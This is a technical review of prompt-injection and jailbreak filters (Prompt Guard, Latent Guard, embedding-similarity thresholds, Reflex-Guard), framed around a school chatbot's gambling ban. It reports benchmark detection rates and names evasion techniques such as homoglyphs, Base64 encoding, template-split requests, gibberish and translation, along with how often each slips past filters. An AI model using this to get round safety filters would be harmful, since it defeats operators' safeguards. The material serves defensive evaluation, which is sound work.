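Outside researchers have found much lower detection rates than Meta did. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on instructions hidden in the text that agents receive from tools such as calendars and databases. The tests used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated agent tasks, and BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. For each set, Liu measured detection rates with every detector's threshold adjusted to flag 1% of that set's harmless texts.

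| | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Prompt Guard 2, 86M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, AgentDojo | 9.5% | 60.9% | 69.4% |
| Detection rate, τ-bench | 2.9% | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| Detection rate, BIPIA | 36.0% | 31.7% | 10.4% |
| Harmless AgentDojo texts blocked at the normal threshold | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Prompt Guard 2 is clearly better than the first version on the two agent tests and blocks almost nothing harmless. The first version does better on BIPIA, probably because Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect explicit attempts to override instructions. Many of BIPIA's hidden instructions ask for an unrelated but harmless task or a different style of answer, without openly telling the model to disregard anything. The first version had a broad injection label that also covered subtler cases.

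That breadth caused many false positives. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the first Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless documents, largely how-to text and documentation. Instructions for a chemistry experiment, for example, are full of commands, so they are hard for a classifier to distinguish from an injection by the text alone.

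For prompts that users type themselves, the results vary just as widely. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of hidden instructions while blocking 0.4% of harmless texts. It caught every attempt to extract a secret from the model. Meta designed it to ignore whether a request is harmful, so its 36.7% detection rate on plainly harmful requests isn't really a failure. Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2* similarly reports a detection rate of 97.3% on Gandalf, a set of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. On another public set, deepset's, it reports an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) of only 0.235, which would mean a detection rate of about 13% if there were no false alarms.

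Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training examples. PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, was trained on emails and tables from BIPIA itself. It caught 95.1% of the hidden instructions there but 2.1% in AgentDojo. It had also seen most of the attack sentences used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, and it recognised them no better than sentences it had never seen. Published scores are therefore a risky basis for choosing a filter. None of these tests separates disguised prompts from plain ones, so they don't show how well the new tokenizer works.

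Meta recommends retraining Prompt Guard on examples from the operator's own application, and the results in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* support this advice. Before retraining, Prompt Guard 2 caught 13.6% of the study's attacks and blocked only 0.08% of harmless texts, which suggests that the default threshold was too high for the data. Retraining closed most of the gap in detection. But as the classifier got better at finding attacks hidden in Wikipedia articles, its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47% over three rounds of training. The rate stayed at or below 3% on every other kind of text. A school that retrained the filter and checked only the overall average could easily miss this problem, which would affect many homework chatbot users because pupils often paste in Wikipedia text.

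### When the filter and the model split text differently

A school that puts Prompt Guard in front of another company's language model runs two tokenizers on every prompt. Their vocabularies differ, so the model's tokenizer may split an altered word into two large pieces while the filter's tokenizer splits it into single letters. The worst case is an unknown token, because the filter loses the letters while a model that reads bytes still has all of them.

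Giving the filter and the language model the same tokenizer would help with unknown tokens, but a small filter may still fail on broken-up text that a much larger model can read, as Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest. An operator can reduce these failures by repairing look-alikes before the filter runs, or by including disguised prompts in the filter's training data.

In *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first version, Meta argues that the gap is less worrying because an attack must get past both the filter and the language model's own refusals, and complicated prompts written to defeat the refusals tend to be easier for the filter to spot. This is a fair point about dangerous requests, but it's much weaker for the school's ban on gambling. Language models don't generally refuse to discuss casinos, so a disguised word only has to get past the filter.

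Language models don't use an encoder like RETVec themselves because they write by choosing the next token from a numbered list, and there is no direct way to turn RETVec's 256 numbers back into a word. Bursztein and colleagues tried several workarounds without a clear result.

### Misspellings and synonyms

RETVec places words with similar spellings close together. A semantic embedding model puts "cat" closer to "dog" than to "car", but RETVec would probably put it closer to "car". It should also put "cassino" near "casino" but "betting hall" far from both, since nothing in its training connects "betting hall" with "casino".

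The same tolerance could make a classifier confuse different words. Changing one letter turns "casino" into "casing", which a pupil might use in a question about computers or sausages. RETVec's training moves the embeddings of different words apart, but it also treats a one-letter change as a likely typing error. The rest of the sentence should usually show which word the pupil meant, and the fall in Gmail's false positives suggests that a good classifier can use that context.

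The classifier behind the encoder can still learn that "betting hall" belongs with "casino", if it has enough examples. When the team trained a larger BERT model on ordinary English with RETVec in place of a tokenizer, it scored 79.1 on a standard set of language-understanding tests, compared with 79.6 when using SentencePiece. Encoding words by their spelling therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning meaning, but the network has to learn it from text, as any other would. If the school trains a small classifier from scratch and "betting hall" never appears in its labelled questions, RETVec won't help it recognise the phrase.

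## Latent Guard: a blocklist of concepts instead of words

A school can't list every phrase that means "casino", but it could list the concept instead of the word. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter of this kind for image generators, programs that draw a picture from a written description. The operator still keeps a list and can edit it at any time, but the filter compares the embeddings of each entry and the prompt instead of matching strings.

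Users can get around an image generator's word list by rephrasing their prompts, just as they can with a chatbot's. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, uses such a list to refuse prompts that contain certain words. A language model could judge every prompt instead, but that takes far more computation. A classifier that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe has to be retrained whenever an operator wants to block something new, such as pictures of a newly elected president.

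### From prompt to decision

An image generator contains a text encoder, a network that turns each token of the prompt into a vector for the part that generates the image. Latent Guard leaves this encoder unchanged and adds a small trainable layer on top. The main experiments used the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Several versions of the open image generator Stable Diffusion also use CLIP. Its text encoder has 63 million parameters, and the new layer has 1.3 million.

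The layer uses cross-attention, a calculation that weights the tokens of one text by their relevance to another. For a concept *c* and a prompt *p*, the encoder produces the token vectors $z_c$ and $z_p$. Trained matrices turn these into queries, keys and values:

$$Q = z_c W_Q, \quad K = z_p W_K, \quad V = z_p W_V$$

$$h_p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The real layer has 16 sets of these matrices, with *d* = 128, and merges their results. Another matrix turns $z_c$ into the concept's embedding, $h_c$.

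The invented two-dimensional vectors from the first section are enough to follow one decision. Suppose a pupil's prompt contains the tokens "betting", "hall", "long" and "division". A filter that averages tokens and blocks at 0.8 would pass it, because the average is again (2, 3), too far from "casino" at (4, 1). For cross-attention, let the query for "casino" be (0.8, 0.2), and let each token's vector serve as both its key and its value:

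| Token | Vector | Score, $QK^T/\sqrt{2}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| betting | (5, 1) | 2.97 | 0.69 |
| hall | (1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| long | (1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| division | (1, 5) | 1.27 | 0.13 |

The weighted sum is about (3.74, 1.88), and its similarity to (4, 1) is 0.98. Latent Guard works with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so the distance is 0.02. It blocks the prompt if the distance to any concept on the list is below a threshold γ:

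$$\text{block if } \min_{c}\,\left[1 - \text{sim}(h_c, h_p)\right] < \gamma$$

With γ at 0.2, the filter blocks this prompt. "Long division" alone has a distance of 0.54 and passes. The weights depend on the concept, so the filter has to compute a different embedding of the same prompt for every entry on the list.

### Training on pairs of captions

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had the language model Mixtral 8x7B write a dataset called CoPro, which covers 723 harmful concepts. For each concept, Mixtral wrote captions of at most 20 words that contained the exact word, and then a harmless version of each caption. In the paper's example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". Two more versions replace the concept, one with a synonym and the other with gibberish. CoPro has 226,104 prompts in total, made up of four versions of each of 56,526 captions.

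Training uses 578 of the concepts, and only the original captions and their harmless versions. It is contrastive, which means that it pulls some embeddings together and pushes others apart. Each batch contains 64 concepts. The embedding of "murder" moves towards the caption about murder and away from 127 others, 63 of them about other harmful concepts and 64 harmless. With one matching caption *u* and the other captions *n*, the usual form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

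$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_c, h_u)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h_c, h_u)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\text{sim}(h_c, h_n)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a small constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and "murder" has a similarity of 0.6 to both the murder caption and the kissing one. Ignoring the other captions, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.002.

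These two captions differ by one word, so the layer can separate them only by using that word. The harmless versions mattered more than the cross-attention. Without them, the AUC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, not far above guessing. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered the AUC on synonyms only to 0.908, but lowered the AUC on gibberish from 0.908 to 0.818. Training takes about half an hour on one graphics card.

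### The word list and the concept list on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four alternatives: a word list with substring matching, two ready-made similarity measures (CLIPScore and BERTScore), and a seven-billion-parameter language model that judged each prompt without a list. They ran separate tests on the 578 concepts used in training and on 145 others that were on the blocklist but not used in training. Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

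| Accuracy | Exact word | Synonym | Gibberish | Exact word, new concepts | Synonym, new concepts | Gibberish, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIPScore | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| BERTScore | 63.2% | 54.9% | 50.9% | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
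| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The exact-word and synonym tests use the same harmless prompts, so any difference in accuracy comes from the harmful prompts, which make up half of each test. The detection rate must therefore have changed by twice as much as the accuracy. With synonyms, the word list's detection rate fell by 51 percentage points on the training concepts and 83 on the new ones, while Latent Guard's fell by only 8 or 9.

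When captions contain the exact words, nearly all of the word list's errors must be false positives, because Mixtral was instructed to include the exact word in every harmful caption. An accuracy of 80.5% therefore means the list blocked about 39% of the harmless captions. The shorter list of new concepts blocked about 21%. The Scunthorpe problem is probably to blame, since the lists matched substrings and had hundreds of entries. A list that matched only whole words would have done better. Even so, the word list beat Latent Guard on the exact words of new concepts. Liu and colleagues recommend using both, with the word list first because it takes little compute.

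Latent Guard's accuracy on exact words is low for a filter with an AUC of 0.985 on the same prompts. This is probably because the researchers used one threshold for all six tests, and a threshold that suits synonyms isn't the best one for exact words.

On two public collections of prompts, Latent Guard scored 79.4% and 70.1%, compared with 47.2% and 48.5% for the word list. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same collections. A plain safe-or-unsafe classifier trained on the same captions scored 73.7% and 65.4%, so comparing prompts with a list of concepts helped.

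### Time, memory and the length of the list

Latent Guard took about a millisecond to check one prompt against 578 concepts and used about 13 megabytes of graphics memory. With lists of 1,000 to 3,000 concepts, the slowest setting took about 35 milliseconds, while Stable Diffusion takes seconds to generate an image. The language model in the comparison took 383 milliseconds per prompt.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the list, unlike in a word search with Aho and Corasick's tree, because each concept needs its own pass through the layer. An operator can save memory by splitting 1,000 concepts into ten batches of 100, but the check then takes longer. The program computes the concepts' embeddings once and stores them.

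These times don't include running the text encoder, which an image generator has to do anyway. A chatbot doesn't normally contain CLIP, so the school would have to run it separately. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens, which is enough for a caption but not for a pasted essay.

### Adding and removing concepts

The results for new concepts show that an operator can add an entry without retraining, but removing an entry may be less effective. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the list, accuracy on exact words fell from 86.7% to 62.0% for the new concepts, but only from 86.8% to 81.0% for the training concepts. The filter evidently still caught many prompts whose concept was no longer on the list.

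Related entries could explain part of this, since a prompt about one kind of violence may lie close to the entry for another. The layer also seems to have learned a general idea of harm. Its embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts formed two separate groups, although it was trained only to match captions with concepts. A school that deleted "roulette" from a concept list would therefore have to test whether questions about roulette now get through.

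A general idea of harm might not help with gambling either. All 723 concepts in CoPro are supposed to be harmful, and the evaluation didn't include a list of ordinary topics that are off limits in only one product.

### Harmless prompts about a blocked concept

A probability exercise set in a casino contains the concept "casino", and so does a request for betting tips. Latent Guard is designed to detect the concept, so it would be working as intended if it blocked the exercise, though the school would consider that a false positive. Cross-attention may make this worse because it gives less weight to the surrounding words that would identify the prompt as homework. Some of that context survives because the encoder lets each token's vector reflect the tokens around it.

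CoPro barely tests this problem. Its harmful prompts for the concept "alcoholic" include a caption about a woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle. When Liu and colleagues generated pictures from the harmful prompts, automatic detectors judged only 22–23% of the pictures unsafe. The *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), which labelled pictures with a different model, found 21% for CoPro. An image can fail to show what its prompt describes, so the other prompts weren't all harmless, but CoPro's labels show whether a concept is present more reliably than whether the resulting image is harmful.

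The harmless half of CoPro is also unusual, because Mixtral was instructed to write a "very positive statement" as well as remove the concept. A filter could therefore do quite well on CoPro by telling gloomy captions from cheerful ones. *SafeGuider* (2025) includes harder harmless prompts, such as ones about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones" and a medical training exercise on gunshot wounds.

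Better pairs might solve much of this. The layer learns from its training captions what to separate, so the school could pair requests for betting tips with probability exercises set in casinos and train the layer to push the exercises away from "casino". Liu and colleagues recommend generating new pairs for each application, though they didn't try pairs in which both prompts contain the concept.

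### Gibberish made for the same encoder

The gibberish test also favours Latent Guard. A computer search chose each string to keep the altered prompt's CLIP embedding nearly the same as the original's. Latent Guard uses CLIP to encode prompts, so the altered prompts still contain the information it needs.

This is a sensible test for an image generator because the network that draws the image receives the prompt through the same encoder. If the encoder doesn't capture the concept, the picture will probably lack it too. A chatbot's language model doesn't process the prompt through CLIP, so the good results on gibberish are little evidence of how well Latent Guard would handle homoglyphs or fragmented words in chatbot prompts.

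### Independent tests

Three later studies measured much lower detection rates for Latent Guard than the original results suggest. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, 2026) tested it on several collections of harmful prompts with harmless counterparts. Kim, Choi and Kim (*Not Safe for All*, 2026) used 2,216 risky prompts and 2,400 harmless captions. Li, Wu and colleagues (*When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, 2026) tested it with five image generators and set the threshold to block 5% of harmless prompts.

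| Test of Latent Guard | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maljkovic and colleagues, ViSU captions | 52% | about 14% |
| The same captions with sensitive words disguised | 18% | about 19% |
| Maljkovic and colleagues, MMA prompts | 81% | about 4% |
| Kim and colleagues, default threshold | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| Li and colleagues, average for nudity and violence | 40–43% | 5% |

(The false-positive rates for Maljkovic and colleagues follow from their precision and detection rates. For the first row, $0.52 \times 0.21 / 0.79 \approx 0.14$.)

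On the disguised captions, Latent Guard blocked harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, so it was no better than guessing. It also blocked 16% of a separate set of everyday picture captions. Kim and colleagues measured 3.8% on captions from the same source. A different threshold could easily explain the difference.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Latent Guard caught 19–25% of the prompts in I2P, a collection of real users' prompts from a public website, but 52–66% of those in two collections made by attack programs. People often describe a scene without naming any concept on the list, whereas an attack program's prompt has to make the encoder register the concept strongly enough for the generator to draw it.

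The results also changed with spelling and dialect, which a concept filter is supposed to ignore because the meaning stays the same. Kim and colleagues added random typing errors, which lowered detection by 1 to 4 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate from 3.8% to between 6% and 9%. Machine translation into African American Vernacular English raised detection from 37% to 52% but also more than doubled the false-positive rate, to 8%. An Indian English version lowered both rates. A school whose pupils write in dialect would have to check false positives separately for those pupils.

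The *Wukong* study compared Latent Guard with a list of words banned by Midjourney, and counted a prompt as unsafe only if the resulting picture was unsafe. Latent Guard's AUC was higher on two collections (0.69 against 0.66 and 0.74 against 0.68) and slightly lower on I2P (0.62 against 0.63). These differences are much smaller than Latent Guard's advantage on CoPro's synonyms.

### Successors without a concept list

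Newer filters for image generators detect more harmful prompts, but most don't use a blocklist. Maljkovic and colleagues' own detector, HyPE, learns a region of the embedding space that contains ordinary prompts and blocks anything outside it. It caught 98% of the harmful ViSU captions and blocked 1% of the everyday ones. HyPE trains only on harmless prompts, but its encoder had already been trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples. *SafeGuider* trains a small classifier on the encoder's summary of the whole prompt, and *InGuard* (2026) combines a classifier on the generator's text embeddings with a second check during image generation. The school couldn't add "casino" to any of these filters, and HyPE would probably allow a polite question about roulette.

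Li and colleagues' method does allow separate topics. It reads the generator's internal activations during the first 15 of 50 drawing steps, and it caught 92–96% of unsafe prompts on average at the same 5% false-positive rate. Each new topic needs its own small detector, which they trained on 144 examples of the topic and 256 harmless prompts. This takes more work than adding a word to a list, but the work is manageable.

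Word lists are still useful. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), 79% of plainly worded risky prompts produced a risky picture without a filter, 17% with a trained text classifier and 12% with a keyword list. The researchers wrote the list for that collection, which gave it an advantage. But the difference was greatest for company logos, where the classifier let 63% through and the list 2%. If the school wants to block particular betting companies, it should list their names as words and use a concept list, if at all, for phrases nobody has thought of yet.

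## What general-purpose embeddings measure: two tests from August 2026

Latent Guard needs a layer trained for its list of concepts. A school could instead build a filter from a general-purpose embedding model, the kind that search programs use. It could store the embeddings of prompts it wants to block, such as "Which casino has the best odds?", and block any new prompt whose cosine similarity to one of them reaches a fixed threshold. Or it could embed a set of gambling prompts and a set of harmless ones, and train a small classifier to tell them apart.

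The fixed threshold is less work because the school doesn't have to collect harmless examples or train a model. But it works only if texts with similar embeddings mean the same thing.

### Fifty-six changes of meaning

Frias (2026) tested that assumption in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* by auditing a drift guard, a program in some AI agent software that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The guard, which was in production use, embeds both versions and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

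Frias tested the embedding similarity check on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. In an instruction about patients who report chest tightness, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.9608. None of the 56 scored below 0.832, and the check flags only scores below 0.60.

A higher threshold would hardly have helped. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites in the test, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the bad ones. Frias measured the guard by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad rewrites it catches and the share of faithful ones it approves. A guard that approves everything gets 0.5, and even the best threshold, chosen using the test's correct answers, got less than 0.58.

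The reason is that people can reverse an instruction by changing one word, while restating it may replace nearly every word. Frias measured shared wording with Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The two drug phrases share three of five distinct words, which gives 0.6. In Frias's material, typical reversals had a Jaccard similarity to the original of about 0.72, and complete restatements about 0.06. If an embedding mostly follows the wording, it will place the reversal closer to the original than the restatement is.

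The guard did worse when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed than it did with negation. Either change could matter a great deal in a clinical trial.

### Separating wording from meaning

These results don't show whether the embeddings contain no information about the reversal or whether the wording merely outweighs it. To find out, Frias built a set of sentence pairs in which wording and meaning vary independently. Frias's sentences were short clinical and software instructions, but the design is easier to follow with a pupil's question. Starting from "How do I stop going to the casino?", the four kinds of partner could be:

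| | Most words shared (Jaccard 0.78) | Few words shared (Jaccard 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | "How can I stop going to the casino?" | "Ways to quit gambling" |
| Opposite request | "How do I start going to the casino?" | "Tips to begin gambling" |

The amount of shared wording is constant within a column, so any consistent difference in similarity must come from something else, most likely the meaning. A test that uses naturally written examples tends to compare the bottom left cell with the top right one, and in that comparison the wording favours the wrong answer.

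Frias reported the results as AUROC, another name for the AUC given for Prompt Guard. Here it is the chance that a pair with the same meaning has a higher similarity than a pair with opposite meanings, so 0.5 is guessing. Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks, which makes 18 results for each comparison:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversals with shared wording against restatements in new words | 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the rest |
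| Same against opposite meaning, with shared wording held constant | 0.440–0.815 |
| The drift guard's own model, with shared wording held constant | 0.535 and 0.440 |
| The two strongest models, complete reversals against paraphrases with equally many shared words | 0.79–0.90 |

In the first row, nearly every reversal scored as more similar to the original than any restatement did. The other rows show that the better models' embeddings reflect the difference between withholding and administering a drug, but this difference changes the embedding less than a change of wording does. The first test alone would therefore give the false impression that embeddings get meaning backwards. The drift guard's model was no better than guessing.

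The experiment has only ten pairs per task in each cell of the design, and a single annotator labelled them. The highest result, 0.90, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. One language model wrote the sentences under one person's direction, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The drift guard's failure is harder to explain by chance. If it normally caught one such change in ten, and the 56 cases were independent, it would miss all 56 only about 0.3% of the time.

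### Choosing a threshold

Frias also collected five thresholds from published software and advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, and tried each with all nine configurations on both tasks. The median balanced accuracy of the 90 combinations was 0.525, and the best was 0.700. The 0.95 threshold comes from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building language-model programs, where a filter uses it to delete documents that repeat others. Depending on the embedding model, the filter deleted 20–90% of the documents that disagreed with the original. Frias looked at the test suites of four such components, and none included a pair with similar wording and opposite meanings.

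Two attempted fixes also failed. Frias used the two-by-two sentence pairs to fit a rule based on the amount of shared wording as well as the cosine, then tested it on the two sets of rewrites from the drift-guard test. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Switching the drift guard to a stronger embedding model didn't help either.

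A drift guard compares two versions of one text, so its task differs somewhat from a prompt filter's. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tested a cosine threshold as a prompt filter. The filter stored the embeddings of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and compared each new prompt's embedding with the nearest one.

Their embedding model covers many languages, so they also tested machine translations of the prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the detection rates when the filter may block at most 1% of harmless prompts, and the English threshold that comes close to this limit. (The thresholds come from a separate calculation, whose detection rates differ by up to seven points.)

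| Test set | Threshold, English | Detection rate, English | Detection rate, translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the stored prompts | 0.79 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Prompt injections that follow common templates | 0.60 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 0.79 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 0.78 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The filter works well only when attacks resemble one another. It caught only a quarter of the attacks even in the collection its examples came from.

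Similar thresholds also produced very different false-positive rates. At 0.60, the filter blocked 0.4% of the harmless prompts in the second set. At the slightly higher threshold of 0.619, it blocked 29.3% of those in Aegis. A school therefore can't copy a threshold from a paper and expect the same false-positive rate. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that the best threshold also depends on the embedding model.

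Storing more examples doesn't solve this. On the first set, going from a quarter of the list to all of it raised detection from 94.8% to 98.1%, but it raised false positives from 63.2% to 80.1%, because each added prompt is another that a harmless prompt can happen to resemble. These figures also cast doubt on a headline result from Alanova and colleagues, that the filter prevented 96.2% of successful jailbreaks on this set. Their counts imply that it blocked about 98% of the attacks to do so, and at that detection rate it would have blocked most harmless English prompts too.

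Semantic caches, which save a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions, have the same trouble with thresholds. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), Xin and Abouelseoud found that a loose fixed threshold returned a wrong answer to 11–34% of requests, although a human check suggested that faulty labels had inflated these figures. They then sent borderline cases to a second model that reads both questions together. An off-the-shelf model helped slightly on one benchmark and made results worse on another. After training on borderline cases from each dataset, the second model beat the fixed threshold in all 18 comparisons. If this carries over to prompt filters, the school would do better to label a few hundred of its own borderline prompts than to keep adjusting the threshold.

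### "How do I stop going to the casino?"

Neither Frias nor Alanova and colleagues tested a question like this one, so what follows is an inference. A drift guard approves text with high similarity, but a filter with stored examples blocks it, so the weakness that let a reversed instruction through the guard would cause false positives in the filter. If the school has stored "How do I start going to the casino?", the filter will probably also block the question from the pupil who wants to stop.

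Changing the threshold may not help, because a threshold can separate two texts only if the one that should match has the higher score. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this argument about semantic caches. Suppose the pupil's plea for help has a similarity of 0.93 to the stored question and "Tips to begin gambling" has 0.70. Any threshold low enough to block the tips also blocks the plea, and a threshold of 0.95 lets both through.

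The numbers in that example are invented, and a good embedding model might do better. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that embedding models were misled in 29% of cases involving negation and 31% of cases where a word was replaced with its opposite, so they were usually right. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), larger models generally handle negation better than small ones. However, operators usually want a small model for a filter.

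The school could also store questions it wants to allow, such as "How do I quit gambling?", and compare each prompt with both lists. This should help with questions somebody has thought of. But if the allowed list contained "How do I stop going to the casino?", a pupil who asked how to start going might get through, because the wording is almost the same. A simpler precaution is to put a gambling helpline number in the polite notice, since the filter will block some pupils who need help.

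### A classifier trained on embeddings

Cosine similarity has no way of knowing which differences between two embeddings matter. A trained classifier can learn this. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the question about starting is (4, 1, 0.5) and the one about stopping is (4, 1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.97. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

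$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

With weights of (1, 0, 6) and a constant of −4, the question about starting scores 0.95 and the question about stopping scores 0.05. This works only if the embedding model records the difference and the training examples include both kinds of question. Results from Frias's two strongest models suggest that some embeddings record this difference.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind for harmful prompts. It uses a small English embedding model with 33 million parameters, which turns each prompt into 384 numbers. They trained seven types of classifier on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts, then tested them on 2,568 harmful prompts from other collections and 2,000 harmless ones. The best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts. Plain logistic regression caught 94.7%, so most of the filter's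 ability to detect harmful prompts comes from the embedding.

The fastest version takes about 38 milliseconds per prompt on a modest graphics processor, 35 of which are spent on the embedding. The 95.9% came from a classifier that takes about 45 milliseconds, but the fastest one caught 95.8%, so the difference hardly matters.

The test data are a more serious problem. All the harmless prompts, in both training and testing, came from one collection, and all the harmful training prompts came from another, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the collections apart by style. 800 of the harmful test prompts were in Bengali, while the harmless collection is in English. A filter that blocked everything written in Bengali would get all 800 right but would be useless to a school with Bengali-speaking pupils.

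### Six per cent or none?

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how many harmless prompts its best classifier blocks. One follows from the precision, which Ahmed and colleagues report as 95.2%:

- The classifier caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful prompts, or about 2,463.
- If these made up 95.2% of everything it blocked, it blocked about 2,587 prompts.
- The other 124 were harmless, which is about 6% of 2,000.

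Another passage says that none of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, which would mean the filter blocked none of them at the default threshold of 0.25. The higher figure is more believable, because the paper elsewhere gives a false-positive rate of 5.4% for logistic regression. At a rate of 6%, the filter would wrongly block 57 of the pupils' 950 harmless prompts each week, so the school should measure the rate on its own prompts before switching the filter on.

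### Encoded and split requests

Ahmed and colleagues ran separate tests on three kinds of disguise, with the default threshold:

| Disguise | Prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish added to a readable request | 60 | 100% |
| Base64 encoding, not decoded first | 100 | 7% |
| Base64 encoding, decoded first | 100 | 100% |
| Request split across a harmless-looking template | 60 | 0% |

The gibberish had little effect because the request was still there in plain words. The decoding step, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, accounts for the result with Base64. An embedding model can extract very little meaning from the encoded text, but decoding restores the original words. The decoder handles only the encoding its programmers planned for, whereas a low number of characters per token can reveal one they didn't anticipate. The published rule for finding Base64 would also need to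 be stricter, because as written it accepts any four letters or digits in a row, including the "casi" in "casino".

The filter caught none of the 60 split prompts. The embedding model averages the vectors of all the tokens, and most of the tokens in these prompts belonged to the template. The prompts' mean score was 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 without blocking any harmless prompts. They also write that most of the split prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would miss prompts with those scores. That range is probably a mistake, because the detection rates they give for other thresholds fit the mean of 0.05 much better.

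Even so, a threshold of 0.03 looks fragile. The highest score for a harmless prompt was supposedly 0.027, which leaves almost no margin. If the filter really blocks 6% of harmless prompts at 0.25, it will block at least as many at 0.03. The researchers suggest using the low threshold only for prompts that look like a known template, but they acknowledge that legitimate prompts can have the same structure.

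### Homoglyphs, misspellings and paraphrase

*Reflex-Guard* has no test of homoglyphs, and direct tests of them on sentence embeddings are rare. The closest is *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), which compared an ordinary language model with a version that represents characters by their appearance. The researchers replaced characters with look-alikes and averaged each model's word vectors into a sentence embedding. The appearance-based version kept the disguised sentence closer to the original in about 70% of cases, rising to 95% as they replaced more characters. Information about letter shapes evidently helps, but current embedding models work from tokens and lack this information. The comparison doesn't measure how often a homoglyph would push a prompt past a filter's threshold.

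Tests with other kinds of odd spelling give a rough idea. For *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) altered long documents in ways a person can read through, such as random capitals, missing letters and digits in place of vowels. They also shuffled the words or sentences of the same documents. A good similarity measure should put the misspelt copy closest to the original, then a summary, then the shuffled text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of five commercial embedding models scored 0.319 and OpenAI's smaller model scored 0.011. The paper describes the scoring in two ways, but under either description the models usually got at least one comparison wrong.

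Paraphrase is supposed to be the strength of embeddings, and here the evidence is mixed. *NLP Verification* (2024) measured how many altered sentences kept a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original:

| Alteration | Small model (22 million parameters) | Larger model (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 99% | 99% |
| Character edits | 88% | 98% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 67% | 79% |

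Rewriting changed the embeddings more than misspelling did. Some rewrites may have changed the meaning of the sentence, in which case the lower similarity was correct. But Frias also found that complete restatements changed embeddings a lot, and a filter with a threshold of 0.79 would miss more of them than one with a threshold of 0.6.

Alanova and colleagues' translations are better evidence for embeddings. A Chinese translation shares almost no words with the English original, but the filter caught 80–88% of the translated attacks that followed common templates, compared with 92% in English. A string-level filter with an English list would have caught almost none of them. Trained classifiers can also cope with paraphrase. The detector that Creanga and Dinu disrupted with homoglyphs handled reworded text well.

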